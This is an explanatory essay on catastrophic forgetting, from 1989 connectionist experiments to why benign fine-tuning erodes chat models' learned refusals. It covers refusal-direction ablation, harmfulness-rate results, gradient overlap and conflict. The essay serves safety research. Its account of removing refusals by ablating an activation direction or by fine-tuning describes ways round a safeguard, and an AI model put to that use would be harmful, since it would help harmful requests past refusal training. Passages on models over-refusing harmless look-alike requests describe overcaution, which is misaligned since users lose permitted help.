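# Representational overlap and the loss of refusals when language models are fine-tuned

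## Forgetting in neural networks and the fragility of refusals

Companies that build chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, so a model will normally decline to help a user rob a bank. These refusals are easier to damage than one might expect. When someone trains a finished model further on harmless material, such as everyday instructions with helpful answers, the model often begins to comply with harmful requests it used to decline, even though the new material never mentions such requests.

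In 1989, psychologists found that a small neural network could learn one set of facts perfectly and then lose it within a few rounds of training on another set. This is called *catastrophic interference*, or *catastrophic forgetting*, and researchers have long tried to explain and prevent it. It is an open question whether the explanation for this forgetting also applies to language models that lose their refusals when fine-tuned.

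### How a neural network stores what it learns

A neural network consists of simple processing *units* joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its *activation*, and passes it on to other units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers the next unit's. In the simplest designs, the units form layers, with input units that receive the problem, output units that give the answer, and *hidden* units in between. The pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network is the input's *representation*.

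Most networks use *distributed* representations, in which many units help represent each input and each unit helps represent many inputs. This overlap is a large part of what makes networks useful. If robins and sparrows produce similar patterns of activity, a network that has learned that robins fly will also give the right answer for sparrows without separate training.

Learning means changing the weights, and the usual method is *gradient descent*. The network computes an output for a training example, and a formula turns the gap between that output and the right answer into a single number, the error *E*. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

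$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An *epoch* is one pass through all the training examples. Training usually takes many steps and often several epochs.

Gradient descent has no built-in way to preserve what a network learned earlier. It reduces the error on the current training examples by changing the same weights that store everything the network learned before. If the training data still includes the old examples, gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit old and new examples together. Otherwise, it can change any weight, including those the earlier learning depends on.

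### The addition experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how bad this could get in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). Psychologists use "connectionist" for models of the mind made of such networks. McCloskey and Cohen wanted a network to learn arithmetic roughly as a child might, starting with the simplest sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt it for *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and report that it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units in a row of twelve, and four more input units marked the operation. The digits 1 and 2 shared two active units, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+4 were very similar, with five of their six active digit units the same.

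McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts (2+1 through 2+9, and 1+2 through 9+2) while continuing to test it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after a second. It was down to 20% by the fifth run, 1% by the tenth and zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy on 1+2 and 2+1 also fell sharply in the first run, even though both sets included them.

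McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training longer on the first set, and freezing some of the weights, but none of this helped enough. The same kind of network easily learned simple addition when all the sums were available from the start, so it had enough capacity for all the facts. The forgetting came from training on them in separate blocks.

People forget more gradually than this. In the standard comparison, a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory for the first adjectives declined gradually, and they could still recall more than half of them when their learning of the second list had levelled off. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, with extra input units to mark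 which list was being tested. The network lost practically the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right.

*Interference* is any change in behaviour on old inputs that training on new ones causes, and it is common in human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the extreme case, in which a network loses its old learning abruptly and almost completely.

*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) made it harder to blame the forgetting on arithmetic or on this particular network. Ratcliff tested several networks on recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before, using standard laboratory procedures and presenting items one after another. The networks again quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. They retained items studied in groups better than items studied singly, but the losses were still large, and adding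 hidden units did not fix them. Ratcliff also found that as learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones fell or failed to rise steadily, whereas in people it improves with study. The explanation that gained the most support in the following years was overlap, the idea that old and new items activate many of the same hidden units, so that a weight change for one also alters the response to the other.

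### Exact recall and savings

All these results rest on what psychologists call *exact recall*. The experimenter stops training, presents the old inputs and counts the right answers. A strict version of the test requires every output unit to come within 0.5 of its target. A looser version counts an answer as right if the output is closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer. Both versions measure only what the network produces at that moment, so a network that has lost every trace of the ones facts gets the same zero as one that needs only a few small weight changes to answer them all.

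Hetherington and Seidenberg separated these cases with an idea that Hermann Ebbinghaus had applied to human memory in 1885. If someone relearns a forgotten list faster than they learn a new one, they must have retained some of it, and the difference in learning time is called the *savings*.

They first confirmed the collapse. With 16 facts in each set (they dropped the sums that the sets shared), the average number of ones facts the networks got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. Then they trained new networks for 40 epochs on the ones, 40 on the twos, and 40 on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the "threes". The networks relearned the ones faster than they learned the threes, with significantly fewer errors over the first 25 epochs of retraining, which suggests that training on the twos had not completely erased the ones. A control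 network that learned the ones and threes together from the beginning did equally well on both, so the ones were not simply easier.

In the paper, accuracy on the ones recovered quickly, from 12.5% to 86.3% after three epochs of retraining and to 97.5% after five. That speed alone does not prove savings, because the networks did about equally well on the threes over the same five epochs. There were savings, but the advantage of the ones appeared only over longer training. When any model regains a lost behaviour after a little retraining, showing savings likewise requires comparing the recovery with how quickly the model learns something new.

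Hetherington and Seidenberg did not dispute that training in strict blocks produced massive interference, but they objected that schools don't teach arithmetic that way. Pupils keep practising the ones after they move on to the twos. When they phased new sums in and old sums out over five overlapping stages, the network still got 91% of the ones right 35 epochs after it was last trained on them, with 2,730 trials on other sums in between. This is an early case of *rehearsal*, the mixing of old examples into new training.

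Later work found that some catastrophic forgetting is more thorough and harder to reverse. Researchers therefore came to measure both exact recall and savings, since exact recall can be near zero while savings are substantial. A refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmful requests, measures exact recall. It does not measure how much of the earlier training remains.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

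A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Nearly all use a design called the transformer. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully or decline to answer them.

Those habits come from further training. In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from written examples of requests and good responses, and for a harmful request the good response is a refusal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare the model's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of how refusals fail, starts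 from models trained either on written examples or with direct preference optimisation, which by design comply with almost no harmful requests. Refusals are therefore learned late, when gradient descent adjusts weights that already store what the model learned in the first stage.

There is some evidence about the form they take inside the model. As a transformer processes a text, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this list and adds its own results to it. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, so one can speak of directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that governs refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the residual stream for each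 group at the tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Every layer and token position gives a candidate for *r*. As the *refusal direction*, the researchers chose the candidate that affected refusal most strongly while disturbing other behaviour least. When they removed the component along this direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction during harmless requests, the models refused those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The result held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

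Arditi and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by intervening on the refusal direction, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But their result concerns activations, and training changes weights. Many weights affect how far a request pushes the residual stream along the refusal direction, and we cannot tell from the direction alone which of them later training is likely to disturb.

### Harmless training, weaker refusals

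*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. A company might fine-tune a general chat model to answer customers in its own style. In the standard form, the training searches for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the desired responses as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

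Each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the response *a* that the model should learn to give. The fine-tuning is *benign* when the examples contain nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also requires that they contain no refusals. This setup closely resembles the addition experiment, because in both cases the training data no longer includes examples of what the network learned earlier, and the quantity that training minimises has no term for it.

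Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured what then happens to refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both prominent chat models of the time. Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, pair ordinary instructions with helpful answers; a third, LLaVA-Instruct, does the same for questions about images. Before and after, they put 330 harmful instructions to each model, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their *harmfulness rate* is the share of responses with the top grade. It rose in every case after a single epoch:

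| Model | Benign training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers followed the official recommendations for Llama, so careless settings do not explain its loss of refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (the number of examples behind each step) generally did more damage. Training for more epochs did not reliably increase the damage, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at producing usable harmful answers. In both models and with all the benign datasets, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

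This interference is not catastrophic by the standard of 1989. The addition network retained nothing of what it had first learned, whereas after one epoch on Alpaca, Llama's responses to about 84% of the harmful instructions were still graded below the top of the harmfulness scale. The harmfulness rate somewhat understates the change, because it counts a response graded 4 the same as a flat refusal, but the average grade rose only from 1.05 to 1.79.

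Qi and colleagues named two possible causes: catastrophic forgetting of the earlier safety training, and an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training only on helpful answers pushes a model towards answering everything. They ran no experiment to decide between the two. They did try something close to rehearsal by mixing examples of refused harmful requests into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate after training was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original 5.5%. Rehearsal worked much better in the arithmetic network, but there it used the same sums the network had learned before. Qi and colleagues took their refusals from another dataset and taught them by plain instruction tuning, whereas the model had originally learned to refuse through RLHF. The partial success does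 not favour forgetting over the other explanation, because examples of refusal would also help a model that had only become too eager to answer.

The basic finding has held up well beyond those two models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight newer chat models, and the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The effect does not always appear, and studies disagree about when it does. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Both studies used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the difference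 must come from finer details of the training or from how each group tested for harm.

Losing refusals also differs from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow task gives a model new harmful tendencies far outside that task. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites emergent misalignment as broader evidence alongside the studies of benign fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may remove a trained refusal by the same process that erased the ones facts. In both cases, the update rule is the same and the old examples are absent from training. The word-pair experiment is a poor comparison because its second list gave each syllable a new answer, whereas a benign dataset does not give harmful requests new answers. The addition experiment is closer, since 2+4=6 does not contradict 1+4=5, yet the network lost the older fact when it learned the new one. The rival explanations disagree about how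 training on one input changes the response to another, such as how training on helpful answers about cooking affects the response to a request for malware.

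## The view that overlapping representations cause forgetting

On the overlap account, how much training on a new input disturbs the response to an old one depends on how similar their representations are. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, made the strongest version of this claim, that catastrophic forgetting follows directly from the overlap of distributed representations and that reducing the overlap will reduce the forgetting. A few lines of algebra are enough to check the core of this claim for a network's last layer.

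### One training step in a single layer

Suppose a network has turned an input into a list of hidden activations, **h**. One output unit multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the *dot product* of the two lists, *y* = **w** · **h**. Such a layer is a *linear readout*. Now train it on a new input whose output should be *t*. If the error is half the squared gap between *t* and *y*, gradient descent changes the weights by

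$$\Delta \mathbf{w} = \eta\,(t - y_{\text{new}})\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$$

Each weight moves in proportion to the activation of its own unit, so the weights of inactive units stay where they are. The output for an old input therefore changes by

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = \eta\,(t - y_{\text{new}})\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}})$$

The old output changes by the learning rate times the remaining error on the new input times the dot product of the two inputs' representations. If any of these is zero, the old output does not change.

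In a toy network with four hidden units, the output is a refusal score, where 1 means refusing and 0 means complying. The readout weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A harmful request with the representation (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the network correctly refuses it. A harmless request with the representation (1, 1, 0, 0) also scores 1, so someone trains the network to answer it. The error is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which brings this request's score to 0. The harmful request was not in the training data, but its score fell to 0.5 because both requests activate the first unit and that unit's weight is now zero.

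Suppose instead that the harmless request had the representation (0, 1, 0, 1). Its score starts at 0.5, and one step at the same learning rate again lowers it to 0, changing the weights to (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, −0.25). The harmful request still scores 1 because the two requests have no active units in common.

Overlap causes forgetting only when there is also an error to correct. With starting weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0), the harmful request would score 1 and the harmless request (1, 1, 0, 0) would already score 0. Training on the harmless request would then change nothing, even though the two requests overlap as much as before. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a later workshop, French likewise wrote that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer coincides with a large output error.

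The same formula also accounts for generalization, in which overlap carries over something we want. If all the weights start at zero and the network learns to refuse (1, 1, 0, 0), the score of (1, 0, 1, 0) rises to 0.5 without any training on that input.

### From one layer to a whole network

In a deep network, training also changes the weights that produce the hidden activations, so the readout accounts for only part of the effect. The rule still works with one substitution. In place of an input's activations, take its gradient, a list with one entry for every weight in the network, which records how much the output would change if that weight moved slightly. After a small step on a new input, the output *f* for an old one changes by approximately

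$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx \eta\,\big(t - f(x_{\text{new}})\big)\;\nabla f(x_{\text{new}}) \cdot \nabla f(x_{\text{old}})$$

For the weights of a linear readout, the gradient is the vector of hidden activations, which gives the earlier formula. In a fully connected network, the dot product is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the overlap of the activations entering the layer multiplied by the overlap of the signals backpropagated to it. Two inputs with very similar activations may therefore interfere very little if their backpropagated signals are nearly orthogonal.

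Researchers call this dot product of gradients, taken as a function of two inputs, the *neural tangent kernel*. The formula treats the output as a linear function of the weights, an approximation that gets worse further from the current weights, and every training step changes the gradients. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), the kernel stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates, but in general it can change as training alters which inputs the network represents as similar.

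It is less clear how well the approximation holds for fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often followed the kernel's predictions when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a weaker finding for large language models, that the *relative* influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work assumed, without measuring, that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to its starting point. To keep the model close, it adds a pull towards the original model during training, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

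For a language model, the error is the gap between the probabilities it gives to every possible next token and the token in the training data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies this analysis to language models, says the error term supplies the energy and direction of the change. Benign fine-tuning still produces error for the overlap to act on, even though a chat model already answers most harmless requests. The training rewards the exact wording of the answers in the dataset, so some error remains until the model gives every one of those tokens a probability of 1.

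Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extended the rule from pairs of inputs to whole tasks. They defined forgetting as the sum of squared changes in a network's outputs on the old task's test inputs. Assuming a constant kernel, they showed that forgetting depends on how strongly the old task's gradients vary along their main directions, how closely those directions align with the new task's, and how much error the network makes on the new task before training on it. If that error is zero, the network neither learns nor forgets. The overlap matrix measures the alignment. If each task had only one direction, the matrix would be a single number, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line.

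The definition counts any change in the outputs as forgetting, including an improvement. The analysis shows that, for a fixed error, an upper limit on forgetting rises with alignment. But closely related tasks may leave little error to correct. The theory therefore does not imply that the most similar training data will do the most damage, and in some later experiments it did not.

#### Refusals that spread too far

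Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied the rule to the opposite problem, refusing too much. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest more than 75%, but they also refused over 20% of the harmless look-alikes.

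Lu and colleagues then estimated the kernel among 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts, using only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable. The kernel was particularly large between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes, and stayed that way throughout training. They measured the kernel's overall size, which has no sign, so their results show how strongly two prompts are coupled but not whether training on one makes a given response to the other more or less likely.

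They also connected gradients to activations. Under assumptions that include frozen later layers, they proved that the size of the kernel cannot exceed a weighted dot product of the two prompts' hidden activations, plus a small remainder. Pushing the activations apart should therefore weaken the coupling. To test this, they added a training stage that separated the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless look-alikes before the model learned to refuse. The resulting models wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts and largely kept their refusals of harmful ones. This supports the overlap account better than the kernel measurements do, because the researchers deliberately changed the representations. However, the experiment concerns refusals spreading to harmless requests, while the loss of refusals would require answering to spread to harmful ones.

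### French's sharpening experiment

French's own evidence came from a far smaller network and a simpler measure. To find the *activation overlap* of two representations, French took the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaged these values over all the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1}{4} = 0.3$$

French proposed that interference is directly proportional to this number. The algebra only loosely supports this, because the dot product multiplies the two activations, whereas French takes the smaller one. But with activations between 0 and 1, both measures are zero when no unit is active for both inputs.

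To reduce the overlap, French devised *activation sharpening*, which makes the *k* most active hidden units a little more active and all the others a little less:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1 - A_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{for the } k \text{ most active units}$$

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - \alpha A_{\text{old}} \quad \text{for the others}$$

The sharpening factor α was 0.2. In each training cycle, the network computes its hidden activations, sharpens them, and backpropagates the difference between the old and sharpened values as an error to adjust the weights between the input and hidden layers. The whole network then goes through an ordinary training step. Over many cycles, a few units come to dominate each representation. The weights attached to nearly inactive units barely change, so learning a new input should disturb only the old inputs that share a dominant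 unit with it.

French tested this on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then one new one, after which French tested it on one of the original eleven. It invariably did very badly at first, with an error on the worst output unit that was almost always above 0.95. So French measured savings, counting the cycles the network needed to relearn the old association. These are the averages over 20 runs:

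| Units sharpened | Mean cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Sharpening one or two units cut the relearning time by at least three quarters, but sharpening four made almost no difference. French capped every run at 500 cycles, so the longer average times may be too low.

Counting the possible patterns helps to explain why two units worked best. With one dominant unit out of eight, only eight patterns are possible, so some of the eleven associations had to share one. With two dominant units, there are 28 possible patterns. French suggested choosing the smallest number of dominant units that gives every input its own pattern, which here is two. With more dominant units, the patterns overlap more. For example, two random choices of four units out of eight have two units in common on average.

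French also found that relearning took longer in networks with more activation overlap, as the account predicts. But this overlap was among the eleven original associations, whereas the account concerns overlap between the old associations and the new one. French reported no comparison with how fast each network learned something entirely new, the kind of control Hetherington and Seidenberg had used two years earlier. Some of the gain could therefore come from sharpened networks learning anything faster.

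Sharpening can do little to reduce overlap when two inputs activate the same unit most strongly. One round with *k* = 1 lowers the overlap of the two patterns above only from 0.3 to 0.29, because the third unit is the most active in both. Within a few years, French also reported that the method failed on large data sets, where representations with so few active units allow too few distinct patterns.

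### Forgetting and generalization

French thought that reducing overlap to prevent forgetting would also limit generalization. A lookup table gives every item its own entry, so adding an entry never disturbs an old one, but the table has no output for items it does not contain. A fully distributed network can handle new items because their representations overlap with those of old ones, but this overlap also makes it forget. French therefore wanted *semi-distributed* representations, which overlap enough to allow generalization but not enough to cause catastrophic forgetting, and pointed to two existing systems that had them.

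One was sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a version with a million storage locations, each with a fixed random address of 1,000 bits. To store an item under some address, the system activates every location whose address differs from that one in at most 447 bits, which is about 445 locations on average. It then adds the item to each location's running totals. To recall the item, the system activates the same locations, adds up their totals and takes a majority vote on each bit.

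Two random addresses share only 0.2 active locations on average, so unrelated items hardly disturb each other. Similar addresses share many more, which lets the memory generalize. In a demonstration with a smaller version of the memory, Kanerva stored nine noisy copies of a picture of a circle, used a tenth noisy copy as the address, and got back a much cleaner circle.

During recall, each stored item is weighted by the number of locations it shares with the address, which is again the dot product of two activation patterns. With 10,000 items in memory, recall retrieves about 445 copies of each bit of the right item, along with some 2,000 bits from other items that tend to cancel out. Kanerva recommends limiting the number of stored items to 1 to 5% of the number of locations. In a saturated memory, old items become unreadable and new ones are not retained. If every possible address activates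 only its own location, and each new item replaces the old contents, the system becomes ordinary computer memory, which is French's lookup table.

The comparison with gradient descent is not exact, because Kanerva's system stores every item at full strength, even one it could already recall. Overlap therefore disturbs old items even when there is no error to correct.

French's other example does learn from its errors. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, described a network that models how people learn to sort things into categories. It has one hidden unit for each training example, and the unit's activation depends on how close the current input is to that example. In the simplest form of the model, the activation of unit *j* is

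$$a_j = \exp\Big(-c \sum_i s_i\,|h_{ji} - x_i|\Big)$$

Here *x* is the current input and *h* is the stored example, both described along dimensions such as size or brightness, and *s* is the network's attention to each dimension. The constant *c* sets how narrowly each unit responds. If the attention is 1 and the input is at a distance of 1 from the stored example, the unit's activation is 0.37 when *c* is 1 and 0.007 when *c* is 5.

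ALCOVE's category outputs are weighted sums of these units' activations, so the dot-product rule applies exactly to training those weights. An input far from the old examples barely activates the units that those examples activate, so training on it leaves their weights almost unchanged. *Human Category Learning* (1993) reports that a standard backpropagation network catastrophically forgot earlier associations when it trained on new examples, and that ALCOVE did not. French pointed out that wider responses make the network's representations more distributed and increase the interference.

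Not everyone accepted that less forgetting must mean worse generalization. According to French's workshop summary, Stephan Lewandowsky found in simulations that activation sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization. Generalization did suffer in models whose hidden units had fixed response ranges that could not overlap. Whether reducing overlap harms generalization seems to depend on the method.

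Refusals have to generalize widely because no training set can list every harmful request. Lu and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples of refusal, and the models refused most harmful prompts. They attribute this to the similarity of harmful prompts to one another. Removing that similarity would leave a model that refused only the requests it had been trained on. Separating harmful requests from harmless ones, while leaving the harmful ones close together, need not limit refusals in this way.

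### Kortge's objection to blaming the representations

A year before French's paper, Kortge (1990) argued in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* that catastrophic interference comes from the learning rule and is not inherent in networks of this kind. Kortge agreed that orthogonal inputs are enough to prevent interference, but denied that they are necessary. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, but half of all possible directions reduce the error, and some of the slower ones do less damage to what the network has already learned.

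The toy network shows how this can work. Gradient descent on the harmless request (1, 1, 0, 0) halved the score of the harmful request (1, 0, 1, 0). A different change to the original weights, (−1/3, −2/3, 1/3, 0), also lowers the harmless request's score to 0. But it leaves the harmful request's score at 1, even though the two representations overlap just as much, because the change is orthogonal to the harmful request's representation.

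Finding such a direction takes some knowledge of the old patterns. Kortge's rule estimates it from the network's own mistakes. The network is an *encoder*, which learns to reproduce its input at the output, so it reproduces familiar features well and novel ones badly. Standard backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that feeds it. Kortge replaced that activation with a measure of novelty, ã:

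$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta\,\tilde{a}_i\,\delta_j$$

Here δ is the usual backpropagated error signal. At the input layer, novelty is the input minus the output. At the hidden layer, it is the pattern produced by feeding this difference through the first set of weights. Kortge admitted that the justification for this choice was weak.

In the main simulation, a network with 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units learned 15 random patterns one after another, without returning to earlier ones. The novelty rule caused less forgetting than backpropagation, and both caused less in larger networks. Kortge made a second set of patterns that resembled each other by taking one pattern and flipping each of its bits with a probability of 25%, so that any two patterns agreed on 62.5% of their bits on average. With this set, backpropagation caused much more forgetting, even in a network four times the size,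 so enlarging the network did not solve the problem. The novelty rule still produced very little interference.

The rule learns each pattern more slowly than gradient descent does, and in preliminary runs it was worse at packing information into a small network when each pattern received a lot of training. It also relies on the match between an encoder's inputs and outputs to measure novelty. A network that turns requests into refusals or answers has no ready-made measure of this kind.

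Kortge's result counts against French's claim that forgetting follows directly from overlapping representations, but it is consistent with the algebra. If the weights move in direction **v**, the change in an old output is proportional to **v** · **h**<sub>old</sub>. Under gradient descent, **v** is the new input's representation, so the change depends on how much the new and old representations overlap. French's method changes the new input's representation, while Kortge's chooses a different **v**. In general, interference depends on the overlap between the weight change and the old representation. Doan and colleagues analysed later methods for deep networks that follow the same principle with less guesswork. These methods store gradients from old tasks and remove from each update the part that lies along them.

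## The view that new tasks overwrite refusals through shared neurons and conflicting gradients

According to the overlap account, refusals and new tasks in language models depend on some of the same weights and *neurons* (the usual word for units in this research), so training on a new task also changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Some researchers look for this overlap by comparing the gradients from safety training with those from training on the new task. Others look for neurons that serve both safety and a new skill, and measure how fine-tuning changes them.

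### Gradient conflict

Let **g**<sub>new</sub> be the gradient of the error on the new task and **g**<sub>old</sub> the gradient of the error on examples of refusal. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(\mathbf{g}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\mathbf{g}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{g}_{\text{old}}}{\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{new}}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{old}}\|}$$

*Gradient conflict* means that this cosine is negative. A small step of gradient descent on the new task changes the old error by approximately

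$$\Delta E_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\;\mathbf{g}_{\text{new}} \cdot \mathbf{g}_{\text{old}}$$

A training step on the new task raises the error on refusals if the cosine between its gradient and the gradient for refusals is negative, and lowers it if the cosine is positive.

Two inputs can have very similar representations without conflicting gradients, as long as their errors push the shared weights in the same direction. The cosine between two gradients ignores their lengths, so a strongly negative value can accompany a negligible rise in error. A rise in error also need not change what the model does, because a refusal can become less probable and still be the most probable response.

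The length of the gradient matters a great deal here because a model that already refuses reliably has little error left on refusals, and therefore a very small gradient. In the toy network with four hidden units, the harmful request (1, 0, 1, 0) starts with a refusal score of exactly 1, so its gradient is zero and no other gradient can conflict with it. One step on the harmless request (1, 1, 0, 0), with a learning rate of 0.25, still lowers the harmful request's score to 0.75. Only after this drop does the harmful request have a nonzero gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients is then −0.5.

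Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use the general form of this result. If training on the first task ended near a minimum of its error, where the gradient is about zero, a later change Δθ in the weights raises that error by approximately

$$\Delta E_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the error. In the toy network, the formula gives about 0.03, which is half the squared change in the harmful request's score. That score changes only because the two requests share a unit. Overlap can therefore cause damage without gradient conflict, so finding no conflict at the start of fine-tuning would not be evidence against the overlap account.

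Gradients may also help explain why some harmless data weakens refusals more than other harmless data. Studies by He and colleagues in 2024 and Guan and colleagues in 2025 reported that some harmless examples have gradients resembling those of harmful ones, and that fine-tuning on these examples has a larger effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result. But examples with similar gradients may also share a format or style that causes the damage, and a later comparison found that harmless subsets with little gradient conflict did about as much damage as random ones. A more direct test is to keep the data the same and change the update. A method called SafeGrad does this by removing the conflicting part of each step.

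### Training in both orders

At any given setting of the weights, the dot product of two tasks' gradients is the same whichever task came first. If conflicting gradients fully explained the loss of refusals, one might expect safety training and a new task to damage each other about equally. Ung and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 on pairs of tasks in both orders.

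Three of their tasks taught capabilities: ARC (school science questions), CommonsenseQA, and the harder, yes-or-no CommonsenseQA 2.0. The other three concerned safety. In ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about a social group is toxic. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes to answer questions, and SaFeRDialogues trains it to respond gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

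| Safety task trained first | Points lost after ARC | Points lost after CommonsenseQA | Points lost after CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |
| BBQ | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

Safety tasks lost an average of 17.9 points when the capability task was trained second, while capability tasks lost an average of only 3.8 points in the reverse order. The safety task lost more in all nine pairs. A symmetrical conflict cannot explain this difference by itself. The two orders lead to different weights, and one task may require larger changes than the other. Ung and colleagues' explanation is that training on two of the three safety tasks ended at points of higher curvature.

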